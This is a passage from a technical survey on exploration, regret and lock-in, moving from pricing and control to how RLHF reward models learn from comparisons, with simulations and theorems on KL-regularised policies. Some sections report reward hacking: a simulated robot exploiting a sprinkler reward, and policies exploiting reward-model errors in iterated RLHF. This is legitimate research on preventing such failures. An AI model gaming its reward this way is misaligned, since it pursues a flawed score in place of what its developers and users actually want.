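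Undirected noise works less well in some other settings. Simchowitz and Foster note that regret grows faster under ε-greedy choice in problems with separate options, and that in general reinforcement learning the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Linear control is favourable because noise in the inputs gives information about every unknown coefficient at once. Even there, the constant multiplying the square root can be very large. Tsiamis and colleagues describe systems in which the unavoidable regret roughly doubles with each additional state variable.

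Outside knowledge can greatly reduce the regret incurred while learning. If the controller already knows the effect of its inputs and only has to learn how the state evolves on its own, regret can be logarithmic. Keskin and Zeevi found the same for a seller that has charged one price for so long that it knows average demand at that price. Sales at any other price, including the best one, then help the seller estimate the slope of demand, so it no longer has to give up revenue for information. As long as the old price isn't the best one, the lowest achievable regret is of order log T. The seller still has to avoid drifting back to the old price, where sales provide no new information. In a simulation of this case, regret grew in proportion to T under greedy least squares and logarithmically under the constrained version.

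### When the model is wrong

So far the learner's model has had the right form, with only its coefficients unknown. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) studies a seller whose model has the wrong form. Demand depends linearly on price but in some complicated way on other features, such as the season or the style of a garment, while the seller assumes that it depends linearly on all of them.

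The seller sets prices partly by these features, so its prices can be correlated with the part of demand that the model misses. For example, a shop might charge more before Christmas, when demand is higher than its model predicts. Because high prices then coincide with high sales, an ordinary regression underestimates how much raising prices reduces sales. More data of the same kind don't correct the estimate.

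The remedy that Nambiar and colleagues proposed is a random price shock. In each round, the seller works out the price that looks best and then flips a coin to decide whether to add or subtract a small amount, which shrinks as t^(−1/4). To estimate the effect of price, it uses only the shocks:

estimated effect of price = sum of (shock × demand) / sum of (shock²)

This works because the coin flip is unrelated to the season, the style or the seller's beliefs. Over many rounds, everything except the shock averages out of the numerator, leaving the true effect multiplied by the sum of squared shocks. Statisticians call a variable used in this way an instrument. After estimating the effect of price, the seller subtracts it from demand and fits the linear model of the features to what remains.

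Nambiar and colleagues proved that regret under this rule is of order √T, and that no rule can improve on that rate. They measured regret against the best linear model rather than the true demand curve. The shocks let the seller find the best rule of the form it assumed, but they don't remove the loss from assuming the wrong form.

One pricing simulation separates the effect of the shocks from the effect of the estimation method. The true price coefficient was −0.90. After 5,000 rounds, the random-price-shock method gave an average estimate of −0.91, while greedy pricing gave −0.50, the edge of the range that the seller considered possible. A third seller used the same kind of shocks but fitted everything in a single ordinary regression, and its average estimate was also −0.50. Its data could have corrected the bias, but injected randomness removes this kind of error only if the estimation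 method makes use of it.

The deterministic rules in the previous sections don't offer the same protection, because their adjustments depend on past prices and on what currently looks best, and so can be correlated with the model's errors.

Nambiar and colleagues also tested the method on three years of sales from a department-store chain, using a fitted demand model to simulate the customers. Across four types of product, average revenue was 7 to 20 per cent higher than under greedy pricing and 3 to 20 per cent higher than under shocks with ordinary regression. These gains are simulated, and the demand model assumes, as the method does, that demand is linear in price.

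Experiments cost more when the seller has to choose from a fixed list of prices, such as $9.99 and $19.99, because it can make its deviations rarer over time but not smaller. Nambiar and colleagues had the seller move one step up or down the list with probability t^(−1/3), and their bound on regret rose to order T^(2/3). Choosing between distinct responses to a prompt is closer to this case than to setting a continuous price.

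### When situations vary enough by themselves

Sometimes changing circumstances vary the action without any added randomness. Suppose the advertiser's costs double in every second round, and the advertiser knows this. Its payoff alternates between y − x²/2 and y − x², so the best action alternates between the slope and half the slope. If it believed in a baseline of 2 and a slope of 1, it would choose efforts of 1 and 0.5 and predict sales of 3 and 2.5. Actual sales would average 3 and 2. The belief could persist indefinitely when effort stayed at 1, but now its prediction is too high by an average of 0.5 in every second round.

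Near the true slope of 2, the advertiser alternates between efforts of 2 and 1, and each round adds about 0.25 to the slope precision. These changes in effort cause no loss themselves, because each effort is the best response to the current costs. By the same heuristic as before, the total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 15, compared with 141 for the best schedule of added noise, and this loss grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

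Researchers have worked out this idea for contextual bandits, in which a learner sees some features of the situation, picks one of several options, and observes only that option's reward. Park and Shirani Faradonbeh (2022), in *Worst-case Performance of Greedy Policies in Bandits with Imperfect Context Observations*, describe the key condition, covariate diversity, as features that cover every direction often enough that no extra exploration is needed. In their model, each option gets new random features in every round, and the learner sees only a noisy version of them. They proved that the regret of greedy choice grows no faster than a power of log T, where T is the number of rounds. However, one set of unknown weights determines the rewards of all the options, so trying any option also gives information about the others.

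*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, under its diversity conditions, greedy choice nearly matches the regret rate of any other algorithm on the same problem, averaged over the learner's prior, so deliberate exploration adds almost nothing.

The guarantee weakens when each option has its own unknown weights. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves that greedy choice is asymptotically optimal with two options and diverse features, but with more than two options it proves this only with some probability. Suppose an option's reward is its weight times a feature that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the learner estimates the weights of three options as 1, 0 and −1. A greedy learner picks the first option whenever the feature is positive and the third whenever it is negative, so it never tries the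 second. If the second option's true weight is 2, it is the best option whenever the feature is positive, but the learner will not find this out, however much the feature varies.

Varied situations therefore protect an option only if it looks best in some of them, or if data on other options reveal its value. For a learner that doesn't know whether this holds, the same paper proposes Greedy-First, an algorithm that begins with greedy choice and uses the observed features and rewards to decide whether to start exploring. It achieves the optimal rate of regret without requiring diverse features, and it never explores in almost all problems where greedy choice is sufficient.

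## What a reward model can learn from comparisons the policy generates

The sellers and controllers described so far observed a number after every action. A person comparing two responses reports only which one is better, and the current policy largely determines which pairs are compared.

### Differences, and only along a chain

Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt and reveals only the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore doesn't change how well the reward model fits the comparisons, and the constant can differ between prompts. It doesn't affect the policy either, because the policy divides its probability among responses to one prompt, so the constant cancels.

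A reward model can learn the gap in reward between two responses that were never compared directly, but only if a chain of other comparisons links them. If people have compared a story with a list and the list with an analogy, the gap between story and analogy is the sum of the other two gaps. Suppose instead that one version of a policy writes only lists and stories, the next writes only analogies and dialogues, and raters never see a pair that mixes the two groups. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, point out that no amount of data collected this way can rank a response in one group against a response in the other.

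Even with a chain, the best-fitting score is infinite for a response that has won every comparison and minus infinity for one that has lost every comparison. All the scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other group. Regularisation and early stopping keep a real reward model's scores finite, but the size of the score for a response that has only ever lost then depends heavily on those training settings.

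### How precisely comparisons measure a gap

Suppose the policy writes response a with probability π(a) and response b with probability π(b), and developers draw n pairs, sampling the two responses in each pair independently. The expected number of comparisons between a and b is 2nπ(a)π(b), because the two can appear in either order.

Let p be the probability that people prefer a. A small increase in the reward gap raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, and the variance of a single choice is also p(1 − p). The information in one comparison is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which is again p(1 − p). Adding this up over all the comparisons and taking the inverse square root gives the approximate standard error of the estimated gap:

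standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × 2π(a)π(b) × p(1 − p))

Suppose that the story about the sky is 1 point better than the list, that the policy writes nothing else, and that developers collect 10,000 pairs:

| Probability of a story | Expected story–list comparisons | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,800 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the standard error is larger than the gap. Reducing the standard error to 0.16 would take about a million pairs, and many good responses are far rarer than one in 10,000.

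The formula also fails with so few comparisons because it assumes roughly normal errors. If the better response appears in two comparisons on average, it has a 14 per cent chance of appearing in none and a 10 per cent chance of appearing in at least one and losing them all. In the second case, its best-fitting score is minus infinity.

Large reward gaps are harder to measure than small ones. At a gap of 5, people choose the better response more than 99 per cent of the time, so each comparison gives about a thirtieth as much information about the size of the gap as it would at a gap of 1. Raters quickly establish which response is better but not by how much, and a policy that weights responses by exp(r/β) depends on the size of the gap.

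Indirect comparisons can help a great deal in estimating the gap between two responses' scores. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat a set of comparisons as an electrical network. Each compared pair is a resistor, and its resistance falls as the pair is compared more often. The uncertainty about the gap depends mainly on the total resistance between the two responses, which adds up along a chain of comparisons and falls when there are extra routes.

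Suppose the policy writes lists 98 per cent of the time and stories and analogies 1 per cent each, and that stories and analogies are both 1 point better than lists. In 10,000 pairs, a story is compared with an analogy only about twice, and those comparisons alone would estimate the difference between the two with a standard error of 1.4. But each is compared with a list about 196 times, and using those comparisons reduces the standard error to 0.23. A reward model can therefore learn how rare responses compare with each other from how each compares with a common one, provided that the rare ones appear at all.

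Han and colleagues also proved that the estimated gaps can converge even when some pairs are compared far more often than others. With N responses whose true rewards stay within a bounded range, all the estimated gaps converge together as N grows if every pair has a probability of being compared somewhat above (log N)/N. Injected randomness could in principle give every pair that minimum probability, but this would require more comparisons than there are responses, and a language model can write far more responses than anyone could compare.

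### Why underrating lasts longer than overrating

A wrong score changes how often people see the response. Take a response that the reference policy writes 1 per cent of the time, and suppose all the alternatives have equal scores. After training, the policy's probabilities depend on the estimated gap and on β, the strength of the KL penalty. The table gives the expected number of comparisons between this response and the alternatives in the next 10,000 pairs:

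| β | Scored 1 point below the alternatives | Scored level with them | Scored 1 point above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 198 | 1,293 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 198 | 89 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000004 | 198 | 0.004 |

At β = 0.1, the policy samples a response scored 1 point too high almost every time, but that response is still compared with an alternative 89 times. If people actually like it no better than the alternatives, those 89 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.2 points, which is small enough to reveal the mistake and correct it. The policy rarely samples a response scored 1 point too low, so that response is compared with an alternative only once in about 1.1 million pairs and stays underrated.

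The last row shows a limit to this asymmetry that doesn't arise when people rate responses one at a time. Comparisons can correct an overrated response only while people still see other responses to compare it with. At β = 0.05, the policy produces the overrated response so often that nearly every pair contains it twice, and such a pair carries no information about the gap between it and the others. Because comparisons depend only on differences in reward, overrating one response by a point is the same error as underrating all the others by a point.

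Developers can ensure that an overrated response is compared with alternatives by taking the second response in each pair from the reference policy. At β = 0.05, the overrated response would be compared with an alternative in about 9,900 of 10,000 pairs. An underrated response would appear in about 100 pairs, because the reference policy generates it 1 per cent of the time. This works only for responses that the reference policy generates reasonably often.

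Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved this asymmetry for ordinary averages in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. They assumed that a learner is more likely to retry an option the better its record, and that the record of an option it passes over doesn't affect its choice among the others. Under these conditions, the average observed reward of every option is, in expectation, at or below its true value. A lucky start leads to more trials, which pull the average back down, but after an unlucky start the learner may never retry the option, so its average stays low.

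Their smallest example uses three rounds. The learner tries both options once, then retries the one that did better, or the first option after a tie. With the success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 used earlier, the expected averages are 0.54 and 0.45, both too low. The bias also occurs under ε-greedy choice, so added randomness doesn't remove it from a finite data set. It does vanish as the random trials accumulate.

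*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the negative bias applies to an option fixed in advance. For whichever option has the highest average, the net bias can be positive, because that option may be on top through luck. Policy training selects in a similar way when it moves probability towards the highest-scoring responses. A reward model can therefore underrate most responses on average and still overrate the ones that the policy writes. The proofs cover averages rather than Bradley–Terry fits, but both involve the same selective retrying.

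### Guesses about responses nobody has compared

A reward model is usually a neural network that computes scores from the text, so every comparison also changes the scores of responses that nobody has seen. This can break lock-in. If people prefer stories as answers to a hundred other science questions, the reward model may give a story about the sky a high score even if no comparison included one, and the policy will start writing such stories. Generalisation can also spread an error, for example when a few badly written stories in the early data lower the score of every story.

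Experience at Meta suggests that developers shouldn't count on reward models to generalise even from one batch of data to the next. Nie and colleagues tested successive reward models for Meta's AI characters on comparisons collected after the models' training data. On comparisons from interactive chats, the models did little better than chance. Adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch, but newer batches barely improved accuracy on older ones.

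Collecting more data from the same policy doesn't necessarily help either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Fitting it to comparisons of the starting policy's responses gives the best approximation for those responses. Once the policy changes, a different approximation would be better, and even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy won't produce it.

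Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but weights each pair by how much more probable the current policy makes it. If both responses have become twice as probable, the pair counts four times as much. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, policies trained this way did better than policies trained with standard RLHF.

The method addresses the reward model's inaccuracy on what the policy now writes, but it could make lock-in worse. If a story has become a thousand times less probable while the list's probability has hardly changed, an old comparison between the two counts about a thousandth as much as before, even though it may be the only evidence that the story was good.

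### Four rounds of retraining

The most direct experiment on the loop is a simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). It started with a policy of 410 million parameters and trained reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, and its scores counted as the true reward.

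In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model labelled the pairs. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a new reward model, always starting from the same base network, and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds and repeated each set-up with eight random seeds, except for one that had four.

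Retraining the reward model reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the two rewards were much closer, and the true reward stayed positive even past that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

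Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked best. The fourth reward model then had 4,000 comparisons to train on, against 1,000 for a model trained only on the newest batch, so its advantage could come from the number of comparisons as well as their variety. To separate the two, one variant sampled comparisons from all the rounds but kept the total fixed. It did only slightly better than using the newest batch, which suggests that quantity accounted for most of the gain. Averaging the smaller reward models from different rounds did not match keeping all the comparisons, though some ways of combining the larger ones came close.

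The starting point for each round's policy also mattered, and resetting it to the original supervised model was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the last policy, training failed to recover from overoptimisation in the second round, and the average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. With the same handling of the comparisons, a policy reset to the original model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's falling entropy. A policy that writes nearly the same response every time gives training few alternatives to reinforce, even if the new reward model is better.

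Added randomness might have helped such a policy, but Wolf and colleagues didn't vary it. Outside policy training, they always sampled responses at a temperature of 1, with a cut-off that excluded the least likely tokens.

Their results are encouraging about overrating but provide much less evidence about lock-in. They measured the gap between learned and true reward on responses that the policy wrote. If the reward model scored an excellent response too low and the policy therefore never wrote it, that error would not have widened the gap.

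Wolf and colleagues also connect the loop to performative stability. A reward model is performatively stable if developers can train a policy on it, collect new comparisons from that policy, refit the reward model, and get the same one back. A stable reward model can still be wrong, like the advertiser's belief in a slope of 1. Wolf and colleagues note that known guarantees of convergence to a stable reward model generally don't cover RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy.

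### Raising the winner or lowering the loser

When people choose B over A, they don't reveal which of the two scores was wrong. Suppose the reward model scores A at 3, C at 2 and B at 1. The policy writes A, the reference policy writes B, and people prefer B. Raising B's score to 4 would fit this choice, but the policy would then write B, every pair would consist of two copies of B, and nobody would ever see C. Lowering A's score to 0 would fit the choice equally well, because B would again be 1 point ahead of A. C would then have the highest score, so the policy would write C next and people could compare it with B.

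The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the reward gap between A and B, so both solutions have the same loss. The solution that training reaches depends on the network and the optimiser.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the harmful solution arising in a small grid world. A simulated robot receives true reward the first time it enters each square containing a tomato. The hand-written reward function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered, so a robot trained on this function goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The task was to learn a correction to the reward function from comparisons between this robot and a reference policy that visits only three of the tomatoes.

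In each round, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took 19 runs from each policy and simulated a preference for all 361 pairs. At first, the reference policy's runs were nearly always preferred. Under the standard preference loss, the learned correction raised the reward for the moves in those runs. The robot began to copy those moves and didn't explore other parts of the grid, including the right-hand side, where there were tomatoes. The reward model overvalued the reference policy's actions relative to everything neither policy had tried.

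To prevent this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages any correction where the original reward function already ranks a pair of runs correctly. Where it ranks them wrongly, the other discourages changes to the preferred run's reward, so that the fit mainly lowers the reward of the other run. Both penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate. With them, the robot's true reward was higher and more stable. True reward also improved in both respects in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, averaged over three seeds.

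An alternative method in the same experiments had no outside comparison. It learned from runs of the current policy, choosing the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. The robot passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler, and runs that visited more of them won their comparisons. The method raised the reward for that part of the grid, so the robot kept returning there and never explored the tomatoes in the top half. Choosing informative pairs did not help because none of the available runs went anywhere else.

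The outside policy doesn't have to be good. The repair method matched or beat all the alternatives even with a randomly initialised reference policy. This is some evidence that undirected variation can be a useful source of comparisons, at least in small control problems with simulated preferences.

The repair method can still lock in on a response that beats the reference policy's but isn't the best one available. The reward function already ranks those two responses correctly, so the penalties discourage further changes to it, and a better response with a lower score remains untried. Lowering the losing response's score works only if the untried response already has a fairly high score. That condition may be harder to meet in a language model, where lowering the score of one response can also lower the scores of similar ones.

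### When an overrated response isn't corrected

New comparisons may not reliably correct even the responses that a reward model overrates. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and retraining on the resulting data reinforces those errors. In the paper's experiments with small networks, this loop was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Such a model may be unable to lower one score that is too high without making other scores less accurate.

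In one simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true reward had a single peak. The reward model was a small network trained on the 50 most recent samples, with five new ones in each of 4,000 rounds. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, even though they added random noise to its choices, with a standard deviation that fell from 0.1 to 0.001. The peak was more than ten times as wide as the largest noise, so the samples covered only a small neighbourhood of the current choice.

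Their remedy is to make policy training account for the next reward model. The practical version for direct ratings adds a multiple of the latest change in a response's score to the score itself. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, this adjustment lowers it more, in anticipation of a further fall. Gauthier and colleagues derived a corresponding correction for pairwise comparisons.

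They tested the correction on a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight candidate responses and trained on the one with the highest score. Another model was the rater and also wrote the response for comparison. On 817 test questions, a judge model preferred the corrected policy 242 times and the standard one 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the rater's true preferences to compute the correction won 440 to 256. The practical gain is small, and this reward model could learn little because only its final layer was trainable. The experiment is stronger evidence for the correction than for how often the harmful loop occurs in large systems.

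### How far repeated comparisons can carry a policy

Repeated comparisons can also lead a policy to behaviour it almost never produced at the start. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick up a cube and put it on a plate, and selected the runs in which it lifted the cube higher. They trained the policy to favour those runs, collected new runs and selected again. After three rounds and 150 runs, the maximum height had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres.

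The method doesn't fit an explicit reward model, but it depends on the policy's own samples in the same way. It works because height varies by degree, so some runs are slightly higher than others, and training on the higher ones makes still higher runs possible.

The initial spread made a large difference. In a simulated version, Rho and colleagues trained two starting policies on demonstrations with the same average height of 15 centimetres. The demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres for one policy and from 14 to 16 for the other. The more varied policy reached about 24 centimetres and still completed the task more than 85 per cent of the time. The other reached about 20 centimetres and succeeded about half the time.

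Some qualities of text, such as length and politeness, come in degrees, so a policy can improve its responses step by step through small variations in them. It is harder to get from a list to a story about the sky this way, because the intermediate versions may be worse than either. If they are, raters would steer the policy back towards lists unless it sometimes produced a complete story.

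## The randomness that KL-regularised policies already have

A greedy learner that prefers option B may never try option A again. A language model trained with a KL penalty can still produce a response it disfavours, because it samples its responses and the penalty limits how far any response's probability can fall. Recent theory shows that this built-in randomness can be enough for reward estimates to converge. But the protection shrinks exponentially as the penalty weakens, and at common settings it may be too small to matter.

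### How far a probability can fall

For a single prompt, policy training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(a) under π − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(a) is the estimated reward of response a, π₀ is the reference policy, and η = 1/β. To find the best π, define

π_r(a) = π₀(a) × exp(η r(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) × exp(η r(a)) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

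r(a) = (1/η) × [log(π_r(a)/π₀(a)) + log Z]

Substituting this into the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

(1/η) × log Z − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_r)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is π_r, the exponential tilt of the reference policy.

Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(η r(a)) lies between 1 and e^η, and so does Z, which is a weighted average of such terms. The ratio π_r(a)/π₀(a) therefore lies between e^(−η) and e^η. A response keeps at least a fraction e^(−η) of its probability under the reference policy, however badly the reward model scores it.

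A policy with this property is equivalent to one that, with probability e^(−η), ignores the scores and samples from the reference policy, and otherwise samples from some other distribution. The KL penalty thus supplies a kind of ε-greedy exploration at a constant rate, which is 37 per cent at β = 1 and about one response in 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The classical results about freezing don't carry over directly, because a KL-regularised learner's belief determines only the probabilities of its actions. Take the learner whose average for option A is stuck at 0 while its average for B has settled at 0.5, and suppose the reference policy picks each option half the time. The tilted policy tries A 38 per cent of the time at η = 1, and about once in 150 rounds at η = 10. Over unlimited rounds it tries A unlimited times, so the learner's average for A converges to the true 0.6. This is still true at η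 = 50, but the policy then tries A only about once in 72 billion rounds.

### What greedy sampling guarantees

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that regret grows only logarithmically when the learner simply tilts the reference policy towards its current reward estimate. Their procedure starts with the reference policy and repeats four steps:

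1. For a new prompt, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other.
2. A person chooses between them.
3. The learner refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. The exponential tilt for the new scores becomes the current policy.

No step measures uncertainty. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees either used optimism, which directs exploration by adding a bonus to the scores of uncertain responses, or chose the second response to be informative.

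Regret means something different here than it did for the advertiser. The benchmark is the best KL-regularised policy, which is itself random, so randomness that the learner shares with it adds no regret. The learner's regret in one round is (1/η) × KL(current policy ‖ best policy), which is at most η times an average squared error in the scores. Squared errors typically shrink like 1/t after t comparisons, and 1/t summed over T rounds is about log T, so total regret typically grows no faster than log T.

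The ratio bound is needed because this average is not over the responses that people compared. It is over a policy somewhere between the current one and the best one. Both that policy and the current one stay within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so no response is more than e^(2η) times as probable under one as under the other. A reward model that is accurate on the current policy's responses therefore can't be arbitrarily wrong on the responses that matter for regret. The resulting bound is of order

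e^η × d × log(NT/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor d, the eluder dimension, measures how long new comparisons can keep separating reward functions that agreed on the old ones.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one of the candidates is the true reward function, that the reference policy never changes, and that the learner carries out steps 3 and 4 exactly. It also assumes a finite list of candidates, though a standard argument extends the result to infinite classes.

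In the simulations, each prompt was a random list of five numbers with six possible responses. Over five repetitions at η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimism, but its regret grew at about the same rate. Greedy sampling also converged at η = 2 and η = 3.

The guarantee relies on injected randomness as well as the policy's own. The procedure already draws half of all responses from the reference policy, a fixed source that doesn't depend on the estimates. For the locked-in story about the sky, this raises the frequency of story–list comparisons from about one pair in 265,000 to about one in ten, so a thousand pairs are enough to expose the error.

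### How large the exponential factor is

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, put β between 0.01 and 0.1 in standard implementations, so η is between 10 and 100. The simulations used values from 1 to 3. The table shows what this difference means for a response that the reference policy writes 1 per cent of the time, if its score is as low as possible and nearly everything else scores 1:

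| β | η | e^η | Lowest possible frequency of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.02 | 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1 in 5.2 × 10²³ |

In the last row, a system writing a billion responses a second would produce this one about once in 16 million years.

The range of the rewards matters as much as β. If all rewards lie within 1 point of each other, people prefer the best response to the worst at most 73 per cent of the time. If they prefer a good answer to a bad one 95 per cent of the time, the two rewards differ by about 2.9 points. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 for a 1-point range and about 6 × 10¹² for the wider one.

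The constant in the full proof, 4η × e^(2η+1), is larger than the one in the headline result and comes to about 5 × 10¹⁰ at β = 0.1. The ratio bound already limits regret to 2 points a round. Even if the remaining factors came to only 1, the theorem would not improve on that limit until there had been at least 26 billion comparisons, whereas Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2.

An upper bound may be far too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary for their algorithm, though worst-case lower bounds show that learners can face an exponential factor when the reference policy rarely produces the best response.

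Suitable exploration can remove the exponential dependence on η. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, studied preferences that need not follow a single reward function, so people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For such preferences, the proof by Wu and colleagues has a factor that grows like e^(9η). Lee and colleagues also sampled one response from the greedy policy, but they took the other from an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of a d-dimensional space of features (numbers describing a response). Their bound grows in proportion to η when η is small, and as √T, independent of η, when η is large.

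The part of the bound proportional to η also grows at least as fast as d⁵, where d is the number of features. This factor is about 3,000 for five features and 10¹⁵ for a thousand. Lee and colleagues suggest that mixing several models or temperatures provides similar variety in practice, but covering every direction in a language model's feature space is difficult.

### When the loop improves its own data

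The feedback loop between policy and data can also help the learner. Kim and colleagues analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. In their version, the current policy generates both responses for every comparison in a batch. If the first batch is large enough, the next policy is closer to the best one and more often generates the responses that need comparing. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit set by the batch size.

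The required batch size depends on coverage, meaning how well policies as far from the target as the starting policy cover the responses that matter. In the worst case, the required size grows exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target, and that distance grows as β falls. The theorem gives no guarantee for smaller batches. The first batch in the sky example had only four story–list comparisons, too few for the guarantee to apply.

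Kim and colleagues also proved that a fixed source of responses can remove the dependence on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution computed before training to make the features as informative as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons grows only polynomially. The method requires a known set of features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

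### Finding the best response before the whole policy

With logarithmic regret, the gap between the learner's policy and the best one keeps shrinking but never closes. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* argues that much of this remaining regret is unrelated to which response is best. It proposes temperature-zero regret, the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response the fitted model ranks first. The current policy still samples both responses for each comparison, but its randomness doesn't count towards this regret.

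Suppose a story is either 1 point better or 1 point worse than a list, and it is in fact better. After n comparisons between the two, the wrong answer can fit the data at least as well as the right one only if stories have won no more than half. The probability of this is at most 0.887ⁿ, which is below one in 100,000 at n = 100. Summed over every n, these probabilities come to less than 8, so even in an unlimited run, the average number of comparisons after which the model ranks the list first is less than eight.

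To recover the whole policy, the learner also needs the size of the gap. If the gap could be any number, its standard error after 10,000 comparisons would be about 0.023. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the odds of a story against a list by 25 per cent, even though the ranking became clear much earlier.

Under the general theorem, total expected temperature-zero regret over all rounds stays below a fixed number. The theorem has two main assumptions. Realisability means that the true reward function is one of the candidates, so no other candidate can predict people's choices better in the long run. The margin assumption is that, under every candidate, the best response to almost every prompt scores higher than any other response by at least some fixed amount.

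The margin and a technical condition on the class of candidates (compactness) together leave only finitely many ways to assign a top response to each prompt. A candidate with a wrong assignment is therefore wrong on at least a fixed share of prompts, and it predicts comparisons of the reference policy's responses worse by at least a fixed amount. The ratio bound preserves some of this disadvantage when the responses come from the current policy. The probability that a wrong candidate fits best then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the total regret is finite.

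The bound may still be very large because it contains a factor of e^(8ηB), where B is the furthest that any reward can be from the average under the reference policy. With B = 0.5 and β = 1/η = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. In the offline version, where the reference policy writes both responses, the factor disappears and the rate of learning doesn't depend on η.

The margin assumption is also restrictive. If a reward model's weights can vary continuously, and one setting ranks the story first while another ranks the list first, then moving gradually between them must at some point produce a tie for first place, which the assumption forbids. A connected class of reward models can therefore satisfy the assumption only if all its members agree on the best response, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorem fits a finite list of well-separated candidate reward models better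 than a neural network.

The paper defends the margin by noting that people can't reliably distinguish very small differences in quality. That is a reason not to worry about near-ties, since choosing a response that is almost as good loses very little. But it doesn't create a gap in quality between the best response and a slightly reworded copy of it.

In the paper's simulation, temperature-zero regret, averaged over 50 runs at each of η = 1, 2 and 3, fell almost to zero well before round 100. The simulation again used only six responses, and the script searched through 47 random problems to find one where the best response always led by at least 0.2 points. The true reward function therefore had a margin, but the candidate class didn't, because it included a function that scores every response equally. Fast learning evidently doesn't require all of the theorem's assumptions, at least in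 a problem this small.

### Which assumptions hold in practice

Some training methods use the latest policy as the reference for the next round, which lowers the floor that KL regularisation puts under each response's probability. Kim and colleagues point out that the tilts towards higher-scoring responses then compound. With the same scores in each of K rounds, the policy becomes proportional to π₀(a) × exp(Kη r(a)), where η = 1/β, and eventually puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Five rounds at β = 0.1 lower the floor as far as one round at β = 0.02.

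An old mistake also lasts longer when each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. If the first reward model scores the story 1.1 points below the list and the second correctly scores it 1 point above, the two effects nearly cancel, and the policy only returns to writing about as many stories as it did at the start. With a fixed reference policy, the corrected score would take full effect.

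The floor of e^(−η) is guaranteed only for the exact solution. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps on sampled responses, and those steps don't enforce the floor for responses that training never samples. Because a language model can compute the probability of any given text, developers could check a set of neglected responses by comparing each one's probability under the current policy with its probability under the reference policy.

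The theorems assume that the reward class contains the true reward function, but one reward function may be unable to represent the preferences of many different people. In that case, more randomness changes which approximation the fitted model converges to, but doesn't make it correct. The theorems also take people's choices as the standard, so the policy learns raters' systematic mistakes.

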